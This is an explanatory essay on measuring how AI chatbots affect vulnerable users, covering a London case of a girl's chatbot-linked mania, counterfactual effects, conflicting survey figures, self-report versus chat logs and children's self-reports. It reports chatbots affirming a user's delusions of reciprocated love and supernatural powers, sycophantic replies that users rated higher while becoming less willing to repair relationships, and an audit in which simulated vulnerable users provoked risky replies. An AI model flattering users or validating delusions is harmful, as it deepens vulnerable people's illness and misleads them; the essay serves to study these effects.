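# Whose report counts when measuring an AI system's effect on vulnerable users

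## What must be measured to know whether a chatbot helped or harmed someone?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI generate replies using large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. People use them for schoolwork and office work, and also for company, advice and comfort in distress. Doctors, regulators, courts and the companies themselves want to know how this use affects vulnerable users, meaning people whose age, illness, disability or circumstances make harm more likely or more severe. Their answers draw on four kinds of evidence, all present in one London case: users' accounts of themselves, observations by people around them, automatic usage records, and health services' findings.

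*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week in which she had a cold, did not sleep, drifted in and out of confusion and behaved bizarrely. She had a fast pulse and a slight fever. She spoke rapidly and was hard to interrupt, had delusions of grandeur, believed her thoughts were being broadcast, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

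Her parents supplied the history of that week. They also told the clinicians about her chatbot use. They had taken her phone away and found a log of thousands of messages that began three months before the hospital visit. In the log, the chatbot's replies wrongly assured her that someone she was attracted to returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, they suggested that she had supernatural powers.

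The clinicians admitted her to a children's ward, looked for an underlying physical disease and found none. They treated her with the antipsychotic olanzapine and a short course of sedatives, and the mania cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home. About two months after the first visit, she had a depressive episode and received a diagnosis of bipolar affective disorder. She later recalled that she would stay up at night for five hours talking to the chatbot, and said "it was like a replacement friend".

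This sequence doesn't show that the chatbot caused the girl's mania, because other things could have contributed. She had a family history of affective disorder, and had herself had anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts. She was under academic pressure and had suffered romantic rejections. In the days before the hospital visit she probably had a viral illness, and she was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) lists sleep loss among the established risk markers for psychosis, but her sleep loss could have been a cause of the mania or an early symptom of it. Chatting for five hours a night could have helped to bring on the mania by keeping her awake, or she could already have been becoming manic and chatted more because she was sleeping less. The start date of the chat log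 doesn't show which came first, because early changes in mood can go unnoticed for weeks.

Aquilina therefore concludes only that, alongside other risk factors, unregulated access to such tools may help to start or prolong a serious mental illness. These are different effects, and this case does not let us tell them apart. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) reviewed the literature on delusions that people elaborate with a chatbot and concluded that no reported case had established causation. A chatbot may have triggered the psychosis, amplified it, or merely become part of its content. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) had a partner's account, a transcript, the hospital findings and the patient's own view, but still called the chatbot's contribution speculative.

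### Exposure, model behaviour, state and effect

Accounts like these fail to distinguish four things. Exposure is how much someone used a chatbot, when, and for what. Model behaviour is what the chatbot produces in reply. The user's state is how the person feels, thinks and functions at a given time. The effect is the difference the chatbot made to that state. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) similarly distinguish system behaviour, patterns of interaction and user outcomes, and warn that measures of them are "not interchangeable".

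Researchers use the word "harm" both for injuries to users and for failures that could cause them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) gathered 119 articles and sorted the harms it found into five groups. Three of these, psychiatric, relational and cognitive harms, happen to users. The other two cover failures in chatbot output, such as false information or a poor response to a crisis, and problems of privacy and regulation. Those can lead to harm, but a bad reply has not yet hurt anyone if nobody acted on it.

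Exposure seems the simplest of the four to measure, but the result depends on how it is defined. Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users turned to language models for mental health. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, give 2% to 24% as the prevalence of use for companionship, emotional support and personal advice. The two ranges meet only at 24%, probably because the underlying studies measured different things in different ways. Similarly, the London girl's figure of five hours a night doesn't show how much of that time went on ordinary chat and how much on her supposed powers.

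Researchers can measure a chatbot's behaviour without human users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one language model play users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability and six aims, such as seeking agreement with a false belief. It held 810 conversations of up to ten turns each with nine chatbots, and another model scored the replies for risk. Concerning behaviour was most pronounced with simulated psychosis and mania, less so with simulated healthy users, and grew worse as conversations went on. The results are good evidence about the chatbots tested, several of which now have successors. They are weaker evidence about how often real users receive such replies, because the simulated users were instructed to provoke failures. The study provides no evidence about anyone's mental health. Li and colleagues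 point out more generally that simulated distress or dependence does not establish distress or dependence in people.

The effect is harder, because it involves something that did not happen. Let Y stand for some state of a person, such as hours of sleep or a score for loneliness. The effect of the chatbot on person *i* is then

effect*ᵢ* = Y*ᵢ*(with the chatbot) − Y*ᵢ*(without it)

To know whether a chatbot helped or harmed someone, we must compare what happened to them with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot or with a different one. Only the first can be observed. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* similarly defines a treatment effect by comparison with no intervention or with another intervention. Randomised trials and related designs can estimate the counterfactual for groups of people,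 but nobody can observe it for any one person.

Whether a chatbot helped or harmed someone depends heavily on what it is compared with. Without her chatbot, the girl might have slept, confided in a friend, or spent the same five hours on another app. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that users who lose access to emotional conversation on one service tend to move to less governed ones rather than to human support. If this is right, a comparison with no chatbot is often unrealistic, and a comparison with a chatbot that would have questioned the supernatural powers is more useful.

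Unlike a pill, a conversation varies with the person who receives it, as Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* Each chatbot message depends on everything the person has written so far, and each of the person's replies depends on who they are. Fresh and Shin imagine an experimenter who assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so the two have very different conversations under the same experimental condition. The traits that shaped the conversation may also shape the outcome. The effects of having access to a chatbot, of the rules that govern its replies, and of a particular message are therefore separate quantities. For the London girl, the corresponding questions are whether she would have fallen ill with no chatbot, whether she would have fallen ill with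 a more sceptical one, and whether the replies about her ancestors in particular did damage.

An effect can also be good, or both good and bad. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt temporarily less lonely after using an AI companion. A replacement friend may have made the girl's evenings easier but also caused her to lose sleep, and an evaluator who measured only one of those effects could misjudge whether the chatbot helped or harmed her overall.

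### What each source can observe

Self-report is what users say about their own use, feelings or symptoms in a questionnaire, interview or diary. In an informant report, someone who knows the user, such as a parent, teacher or partner, describes what they have observed. In a proxy report, someone answers in the user's place. A mother is an informant when she says that her daughter has not slept for a week, and a proxy when she fills in a loneliness questionnaire as she thinks her daughter would.

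A behavioural log is an automatic record of use, from times and message counts to the full text of conversations. A clinical outcome is a diagnosis, a clinician's rating, a hospital contact, self-harm or a death, as health services or other authorities record it. (The FDA uses that phrase more widely, for anything that describes how a person feels, functions or survives, whoever reports it.)

| Source | Exposure | Model behaviour | User's state |
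|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Use that the person noticed and remembers | Replies that the person remembers | Feelings and inner symptoms, such as despair or hearing voices |
| Informant report | Visible use, such as a phone in bed | Nothing, unless the informant reads the messages | Outward signs: sleep, speech, withdrawal |
| Behavioural log | Times and amounts, on the recorded account only | The replies themselves, if the log keeps the text | Only what the user typed |
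| Clinical outcome | Nothing, unless a clinician asks | Nothing, unless a clinician reads the messages | Signs on examination, diagnoses, self-harm, death |

The table has no column for the chatbot's effect because none of the sources observes it. A user can believe that a chatbot saved or ruined her, and a parent can be certain of it, but both are giving opinions, sometimes well-informed ones, about what would have happened without the chatbot.

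The entries for the user's state follow a distinction in the FDA's glossary. Only the patient can report pain, nausea or other symptoms that nobody else perceives. An observer can report signs and behaviour, without medical interpretation. A clinician adds trained judgement but can't directly perceive what the patient feels. So when a girl says she is fine and her mother says she has stopped eating with the family, they may both be right, since the mother is describing her daughter's behaviour, not her feelings.

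### Constructs and errors

A construct is the concept a measure is meant to capture, such as loneliness or psychosis. Emotional reliance, which comes up often in chatbot research, is an attachment to a chatbot that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Because such constructs can't be measured directly, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend a sequence from political science. Researchers start with the loose idea, narrow it to an explicit definition with observable signs, build an instrument that detects those signs, and only then collect scores. For emotional reliance, the signs might include cancelled plans, neglected schoolwork and distress when the service is down. Users, parents and clinicians can all help decide on the signs, which is a separate task from writing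 the questionnaire.

Skipping that step leads to measures like the daily message count. A student who asks a hundred revision questions in a day scores high on it, while someone who writes two messages a night to an AI partner and has stopped seeing friends scores near zero.

That is a failure of validity, which the main American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement jointly define as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use (Shepard, 2016). The same number can therefore be valid for one purpose and useless for another. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Augustin and colleagues calculate that this is about half a million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. The figure may be a good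 guide to how often ChatGPT should be ready for such a conversation. Interpreting it as a count of people with psychosis would require evidence from clinical interviews, and interpreting it as a count of people whom ChatGPT made ill would also require evidence about whether they would have become ill without it.

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results across occasions, questionnaire items or raters. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the reliability of theirs by having two different language models score the same conversations. The scores correlated at 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. Two clinicians' ratings of the same single turn for concerning behaviour correlated at only 0.41. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the models scored whole conversations, but 0.41 is low for trained judges. The models' higher agreement doesn't show that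 they are better judges, because two models with similar training could make the same mistakes. Stronger evidence for the automated ratings is that, on single turns, they correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, divides measurement error into random and systematic kinds. A simple way to write this is

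observed score = true value + systematic bias + random error

Averaging many answers reduces random error but not bias. If a teenager rates her loneliness every Friday, her answers will vary with quarrels, exams and bad nights, and an average over many Fridays comes closer to the truth. But if she plays down her chatbot use every week because she fears losing her phone, a year's average will be just as understated. Adding participants doesn't help either if they all have the same reason to hide their use.

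A steady bias cancels out when researchers compare the same person before and after, but a bias that changes can be mistaken for a real effect. Suppose a girl answers frankly until her parents confiscate her phone, and guardedly after that. Her reported use will fall and her reported mood may rise, so the confiscation will look like a success whether or not anything improved. Records can be biased too. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), a study of hospital files, lists ascertainment bias among its limitations, meaning that some cases are more likely than others to be noticed and written down.

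### Who is vulnerable, and when

Minors usually come first in lists of vulnerable users. For chatbots in particular, Xu and colleagues note that a child may form expectations of what a relationship is before being able to question them, and the conversation may not reveal this. People with psychosis tend to reach confident beliefs on little evidence, as Dohnány and colleagues note, so an agreeable chatbot is risky for them. A supportive reply can also reinforce the inflated confidence and urgency of mania, or the hopelessness and withdrawal of depression. For someone with an eating disorder, even a plain factual answer can be dangerous. Medvedeva, Boyko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and mental health*, tested five chatbots with a user who weighed 53 kg, felt fat and wanted a diet of 500 and then 300 kilocalories a day. People with dementia or an intellectual disability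 may find it harder to spot a confidently stated falsehood, and harder to recount it afterwards. Isolated people, according to Dohnány and colleagues, tend both to use chatbots for longer and to attribute human qualities to them.

Such lists are useful for deciding whom to study but poor for sorting individuals. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which category's rules should apply. Vulnerability can also change within months, after a diagnosis or a divorce, and the same person may be hard to mislead about facts but easily drawn into an attachment. The British financial regulator's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* similarly treats vulnerability among bank customers as a spectrum of risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with the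 chatbot Claude and found that severe vulnerability often came from several burdens at once. Most of these users had some support, but with gaps, and even people with robust support sometimes turned to the chatbot in a crisis.

Using a chatbot can change how vulnerable someone is. Xu and colleagues borrow the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for cases where a response meant to help makes a person more vulnerable, as when a system relieves loneliness but displaces the friendships that would have ended it. A study that measures vulnerability only once would miss this change. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that psychologically vulnerable users had lower and more volatile emotion scores than healthy users, both during use and afterwards. But people who are already unwell would be expected to score lower with or without a companion, so the difference is not by itself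 evidence that the companion harmed them.

Aquilina counts loneliness among the vulnerabilities that the London girl brought to the chatbot. That may be right, but her loneliness may also have deepened during the three months of nights she spent with the chatbot as a replacement friend. In that case, part of it should be counted as an outcome. Only a measurement of her loneliness before the first message could have distinguished what she brought from what developed later, and nobody had a reason to take one.

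## How accurate are users' own accounts?

A month before the London girl fell ill, a researcher might have asked her how often she used a chatbot for emotional support. She would have had to interpret the question, recall the relevant occasions, estimate a frequency from them, and choose an answer she was willing to give. Survey researchers have described answering in these four steps since the 1980s, and a person can go wrong at any of them.

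The question's wording alone might have led her to give a misleading answer. She thought of the chatbot as a replacement friend, so she could honestly have said yes to a question about company and no to one about support. The examples in a question matter too. A teenager who talks every night to a character on a role-play app may not count that as chatbot use if the questionnaire mentions only ChatGPT and Copilot.

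Recall is hardest for behaviour that is frequent and mixed in with other activities, because separate occasions are hard to tell apart. In a meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) apply this point to phones and social media, which people use in many short bursts and often while doing something else. Chatbot use is similar. A student may keep one conversation open all evening, switching between getting help with an essay and discussing a quarrel with a friend. Months later, she may remember the one night when she was desperate but forget forty evenings of small worries.

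Few users count how often or how long they talk to an AI system, so they estimate, saying perhaps that they use it most nights for about an hour. Their estimates depend on how they see themselves as well as on what they remember. Someone who thinks of herself as independent will probably underestimate her use. Parry and colleagues conclude that people's reports of their behaviour show what they believe they do, which may differ from what they actually do.

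Users may give answers that make them look good or keep them out of trouble, a tendency called social desirability. A teenager may report using a chatbot for revision but leave out the nights when she asked it for comfort. The response options also limit what she can report. On a scale that stops at "daily", five hours a night and two minutes a night look the same.

### Why published figures run from 2.7% to 25%

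Surveys of how many young people use AI for mental health support show how much these steps matter. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and several universities surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 twice in 2025. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.1% used AI this way in the spring survey. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.2% in the November survey. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% among teenagers.

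The English figures are further apart. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.7%. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, found 25% among almost 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales. Its technical report, *Children, violence and vulnerability 2025* (2025), includes the full questionnaire.

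| Survey | Respondents | Date | Terms of the question | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, spring | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | February–March 2025 | Sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous | None stated | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, November | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Asked an AI chatbot for advice about their mental health, when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% |
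| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Used chatbots "to get emotional support or advice" | Ever | 12% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 pupils in England, aged about 11–18 | February–May 2025 | Accessed "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)" for mental health support | Past year | 2.7% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | 10,835 teenagers in England and Wales, aged 13–17 | May–July 2025 | Used "online or digital sources of advice or support", with AI chatbots as one option | None stated | 25% |

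Chance can't explain the gap between the last two rows. If both samples were random, the margins of error would be about 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points. Neither sample was random, and the questions differed. The Youth Endowment Fund's printed question mentions neither mental health nor the past year. Many teenagers will have read it as being about mental health because it follows a block of questions about diagnoses and treatment, but someone who had asked ChatGPT for advice about a friend or a revision timetable could truthfully have ticked the box. The charity's announcement, *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, presents the answers as use of chatbots for mental health support in the past year.

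Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that their figure is low because of how their survey framed the question. Many surveys ask what people use AI for and include emotional support among the options. Theirs asked what mental health support pupils had accessed and listed AI alongside sources ranging from websites to specialist services. A pupil thinking about counsellors may not count a late-night chat with AI as support. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the Youth Endowment Fund also listed chatbots among helplines, apps and online therapists, and its figure was 25%. The difference in wording between "mental health support" and "advice or support" probably matters more. The term "LLM" may also matter more, since an 11-year-old is unlikely to know it.

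The samples also differed. More than half of the pupils in the school survey were aged about 11 to 14, and younger adolescents use chatbots less for this purpose. In the November US survey, the odds of use were 2.84 times as high at ages 15 to 17 as at 12 to 14. The schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and a quarter of the pupils who agreed to take part never reached the question. The Youth Endowment Fund recruited through commercial online panels, whose members may spend more time online than other teenagers. Researchers could separate the effects of wording and sampling by putting each question to a random half of the same sample.

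Age also explains part of the gap between Pew's 12% and the November survey's 19.2%. The November survey included people aged 18 to 21, whom Pew left out, and use among them was 24.1%. Without them, the November figure is about 16%, for ages 12 to 17.

The rise from 13.1% to 19.2%, which Okechukwu and colleagues cite as rapid growth, may partly reflect differences between the surveys. According to the November paper, its wording differed slightly from the earlier survey's, and the spring survey combined two panels while the later one used only one. The whole increase was also among people who sought such advice less than once a month. The share of all respondents who sought it at least monthly hardly changed, from 8.6% in spring (65.5% of users) to 8.2% in November (42.8% of users). The additional users may have been newcomers trying it out, or the later question may have picked up more one-off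 conversations.

Asking about a shorter period doesn't always produce a lower figure. In the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), a quarter of 2,020 students had used generative AI for such support within six months. The respondents were older than most of those in the table, and students who already used AI for support may have been more willing to answer.

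None of these surveys measured how many users hid their use. In the November survey, 63.3% of the Americans who reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody else. Other users may have hidden it from the survey too. The English pupils answered anonymously, but during the school day. The Youth Endowment Fund had parents of 13- to 15-year-olds answer some opening questions and then hand the survey over. It asked the children to finish in private, but not every parent will have allowed this.

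Careless answers, by contrast, inflate the count, and they distort small percentages most. If 2% of the 24,132 pupils clicked at random and half of those ticked the AI box, they would produce about 240 false reports, more than a third of the 662 that the survey recorded. The Youth Endowment Fund removed 4,109 responses for problems such as suspicious answers, impossible speed or repeatedly choosing the same extreme option. Such checks help, but they can't identify a teenager who ticks one box as a joke.

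### How self-reports compare with logs

Researchers can measure the error in a person's own estimate directly when they also have an automatic record. Parry and colleagues gathered 106 such comparisons from 47 sources, mostly about phones and social media. Across the 66 comparisons of reported with logged use, the average correlation was 0.38, so differences in logged use account for only about 14% of the differences in what people report.

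The researchers also compared group averages. The mean estimate came within 5% of the logged mean in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so no standard correction, such as adding a fifth to every estimate, would make the reports accurate.

Another 40 comparisons set logged use against questionnaires about problematic use, which cover things like loss of control. The correlation was 0.25. This is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because people can use a phone for hours without trouble or be miserable about using it for forty minutes. Still, a high score on such a questionnaire is a poor guide to how much the person used the device.

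Logs can also be wrong, because some trackers count an app as in use when it is only running in the background. Parry and colleagues still consider logs the better measure of use, which seems right for how long and how often people use an app.

These comparisons provide a baseline for chatbots but don't measure them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison for one aspect of chatbot use, what people ask for. They distinguished requests that hand a personal judgement or decision to the chatbot from requests that leave it with the user. For example, asking "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" hands over the judgement, while asking what might bear on whether the criticism was fair leaves it with the user. They used four roles of each kind, covering interpretation, moral judgement, decisions and personal writing.

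The researchers recruited American adults who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Participants first said which of the eight roles they used AI for and ranked those roles by frequency. They then downloaded their chat histories and loaded them into a tool that used a language model to label each message. In total, 52 people contributed labels for 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

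Only 12 of the 52 people named their most frequent role correctly. Random guessing among eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. People were also more likely to underreport roles that hand judgement to the AI. When one of these roles was among a person's three most frequent, that person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. Across the group, letting the AI decide was the most common role in the logs but came third in the self-reports. Asking it to lay out different perspectives was second to last in the logs but came second in the self-reports.

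Older messages don't explain the mismatch. Participants had ranked their use over the past six months, and the 49% and 19% stayed the same when Cheng and colleagues counted only messages from that period.

It is less clear which step of answering went wrong. Participants may have forgotten, or preferred to see themselves as people who make up their own minds. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, they may also have understood the roles differently from how the labelling program applied them. The program agreed with each of two human experts on 72% to 74% of test messages, which is decent for nine categories but leaves room for error. A person who thinks in terms of conversations may also rank roles differently from a program that counts messages, since one difficult decision can take fifty messages.

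After seeing the results, 92% of participants agreed that the report accurately reflected their use. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" People accepted the result even though it was unflattering, which supports the labels, but people also tend to defer to an official-looking chart. The sample is a bigger limitation. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished, so the study describes fairly heavy users who were willing to have their histories analysed. It doesn't cover minors.

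### How reporting errors distort a correlation

A reader might suppose that rough estimates are good enough for finding out whether heavier users are lonelier. Suppose that true use and true loneliness correlate at 0.30. Researchers measure loneliness well but rely on people's reports of their use, which correlate at 0.40 with true use, close to the average that Parry and colleagues found. If the errors in those reports have nothing to do with loneliness, then

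observed correlation = 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 85 people, but for a correlation of 0.12 it needs about 540. A study of 100 users would probably miss the weaker correlation, and researchers might report that chatbot use and loneliness are unrelated.

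It is tempting to conclude that any correlation that does show up must be an underestimate. That holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that a person's distress on the day colours both answers. Someone having a bad week feels that she has been on the chatbot constantly, and also that she has no friends. In units of standard deviation, her answers might follow this pattern:

reported use = 0.4 × true use + 0.5 × distress + random error

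reported loneliness = 0.8 × true loneliness + 0.5 × distress + random error

To keep the arithmetic simple, let that day's distress be unrelated to true use and true loneliness. The observed correlation is then

(0.4 × 0.8 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.096 + 0.25 ≈ 0.35

This correlation is higher than the true 0.30 and almost three times the earlier 0.12, although reported use is no less accurate. If true use and true loneliness were unrelated, the researchers would still observe a correlation of 0.25. A larger sample would make them more confident in this false correlation without correcting it.

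Errors can also hide a relationship. If lonely people are ashamed of how much they talk to a chatbot and understate it, the observed correlation between loneliness and chatbot use will shrink and may even turn negative.

Parry and colleagues think errors in reported media use are probably systematic rather than random, though they call this an open question. Several studies found that accuracy depended on how much people used the medium, and one found it varied with their wellbeing. If the same is true of chatbot use, a correlation between two answers from the same questionnaire could be too high or too low.

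This affects some of the findings about who uses AI for support. In the English school survey, pupils who said they were often lonely had 1.58 times the odds of reporting such use, after adjustment for other characteristics. The difference may well be real, but both answers came from the same pupils in the same sitting, and distress may also change how a pupil reads the question. Two girls might ask a chatbot the same thing about a falling-out with friends, and only the one who is struggling might remember it as mental health support. Measuring use from logs and loneliness from the pupil's own account would remove much of this problem, because her mood could then affect only one of the two measures.

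### Why satisfaction is not wellbeing

Companies and researchers often ask users whether a reply was good or whether a chatbot helped. The answers tend to be favourable, though how favourable depends on the options. In both American surveys about 92% of users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, though in the November survey just 25% chose "very helpful". In the English survey only 55.9% rated the support as helpful. The Americans had two positive options, "very helpful" and "somewhat helpful", one negative option, "not helpful", and no neutral one. The English pupils could choose "neither helpful nor unhelpful", and 31.4% did.

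A user may sincerely report that an AI was helpful and still need support, because a conversation can help with a bad evening without solving the underlying problem. Among the English pupils who had used AI for support, 63.2% said they had wanted more support from somewhere.

A bigger difficulty is that people may like replies that are bad for them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier paper by Cheng and other colleagues, participants discussed personal conflicts with language models. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. An evaluator who saw only the ratings would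 therefore have preferred the sycophantic model.

Cheng and colleagues cite a large analysis of real conversations, which found that "disempowering" exchanges could receive higher approval ratings from users. In such exchanges the user hands over a judgement that is properly their own, for example by having the chatbot write, word for word, a personal message on a matter of values. The ratings show that approval can't serve as evidence of the user's interests, though they don't establish that anyone came to harm, because they don't measure what happened afterwards. McBain and colleagues likewise warn that the high perceived helpfulness in their November figures may partly reflect flattery.

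Much of this is due to timing, because people rate a reply when it has just relieved their uncertainty or hurt feelings. The harm comes later and may affect someone they weren't thinking about, such as a friend who never gets an apology. The London girl would probably have given high ratings to the replies assuring her that her feelings were returned.

An evaluator can set ratings aside without overruling users about their own lives, by asking the same users a different question later, when they have more information. After seeing the analysis of their histories, 23 of the 52 participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and four wanted to use it more. On personal questions, only six leaned towards an AI that tells them what to do, while most wanted either help in reaching their own conclusions or an equal balance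 of the two. These answers are also self-reports, and the study's plain-language labels may have influenced them, because few people like to admit that they want a machine to "tell me what to think or do". Still, they are better evidence of what users want for themselves than a thumbs-up given mid-conversation.

### What self-report does well

Most of the evidence against self-report concerns amounts and kinds of use. It doesn't show that people are wrong about how they feel. People are the first to know of their own loneliness, dread or hopelessness, so if a girl says she is lonely, data from a phone tracker can't prove her wrong.

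An accurate self-report still depends on a good question. Both English surveys used validated scales, which are sets of questions that researchers have tested on many people to find out whether the answers are consistent and track what they are supposed to measure. The school survey included a 25-item scale of anxiety and depression symptoms. The Youth Endowment Fund used the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, in which teenagers mark 25 statements, such as "I worry a lot", as not true, somewhat true or certainly true.

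Several questions work better than one because random slips tend to cancel out. If a single question has a reliability of 0.5, where 1 means perfectly consistent, a standard formula gives the reliability of four equally good questions on the same subject:

(4 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8

Fixed wording also makes surveys comparable, which the prevalence figures are not. And a scale can ask about an embarrassing subject indirectly. The short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a widely used questionnaire, asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated, without using the word "lonely".

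People can still conceal things or misremember when they answer a scale. A teenager filling in a 25-item questionnaire about the last six months still has to average over that whole period. Parry and colleagues found no significant difference in how well scales and single estimates matched logs, although only six of the 66 comparisons involved scales.

Diaries deal with that problem better. Participants answer a few questions every evening, or whenever their phone prompts them, so they have to remember hours instead of months. A diary can also show swings that an average hides. If the London girl had kept one, it might have recorded when her nights grew shorter and whether she felt less lonely after talking to the chatbot or only during the conversation. But people tire of diaries, and noting down every conversation may change how often they have one. They are also likely to skip entries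 on their worst days, so a researcher who averages only the completed entries will make a bad month look better than it was. In the week before the hospital visit, when she was confused and not sleeping, the girl might have skipped every entry or written that she had never felt better.

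## When can a child or an unwell person answer for themselves?

A diary entry in which the London girl wrote that she had never felt better could have been sincere and still a poor guide to her health. Age, disability and illness affect people's answers in different ways but seldom make them worthless. How useful an answer is depends a lot on whether the question suits the person.

The question "Has the chatbot made your life better?" is unsuitable for almost everyone. It specifies no time period, relies on an abstract idea and encourages a yes. It also requires users to guess what their lives would have been like without the chatbot. Researchers can design the study to estimate that, and ask users only about things they can notice.

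### Children

*Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children* (Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 81 studies of how people under 19 answer questions about their health, and concluded that children under five can't answer them reliably. In one study, three-year-olds tended to say yes even when they knew the answer was no. By five or six, children no longer did this when the question was about what they liked.

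Children struggle with questions about time for longer than with other questions. Only 40% of children aged four to seven in cancer treatment understood "yesterday". Coombes and colleagues advise asking children under eight about the past 48 hours at most. From about eight, children can usually answer questions about the past one or two weeks.

Young children also have trouble with rating scales. Until about seven, they tend to think in either/or terms, and four-year-olds who are shown three faces mostly point to one of the two at the ends. The reviewers recommend two possible answers for ages five to seven and three after that. Many children over eight can explain what a five-point scale means, but three statistical analyses of answers from people aged 8 to 18 found that the five options didn't work as an ordered sequence and that three worked better.

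In a Dutch study of 222 children aged 8 to 16, negative wording didn't make answers less reliable, but the children responded differently to negative questions than to positive ones. A researcher therefore can't assume that a child who rejects "I am not lonely" would agree equally strongly with "I am lonely".

The PedsQL, a 23-item questionnaire about physical, emotional, social and school life, gives younger children simpler answer choices. Children aged eight and over choose from five answers, ranging from "never" to "almost always" a problem. Those aged five to seven choose from three, each with a face from happy to sad, and an adult reads the questions aloud. *How young can children reliably and validly self-report* (Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle, 2007) analysed the answers of 8,591 children aged 5 to 16. Even among five-year-olds, most of the scales had a reliability above 0.70, the usual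 minimum for comparing groups. Children with chronic illnesses also reported a lower quality of life than healthy children, as one would expect.

This evidence is weaker for the youngest children than it looks. About 70% of the whole sample answered by post, and parents of five- to seven-year-olds were instructed to fill in a parent's version first and then help their child. Some of the children's answers may therefore reflect their parents' views. The questions also covered a whole month. A six-year-old who judges the month by how she feels this morning can still give consistent answers, so high reliability doesn't show that she remembered the month.

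A researcher could ask a six-year-old who talks to an AI toy "Do you feel happy or sad right now?" before and after play, and show two faces to point at. Faces work better for questions about mood than for other questions. For example, children report more pain when a pain scale starts with a smiling face instead of a neutral one, perhaps because they are partly rating their mood. A ten-year-old could answer "In the past week, how often did you feel left out: never, sometimes or a lot?" She could also say whether she mostly felt better, worse or the same after talking to the chatbot.

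### People with an intellectual disability

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree whatever the question. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, that people automatically accept a statement as they take it in and need further effort to reconsider and reject it. Someone who is tired or confused may not make that effort. An acquiescent user might agree both that the chatbot had made her life better and that it had made her life worse.

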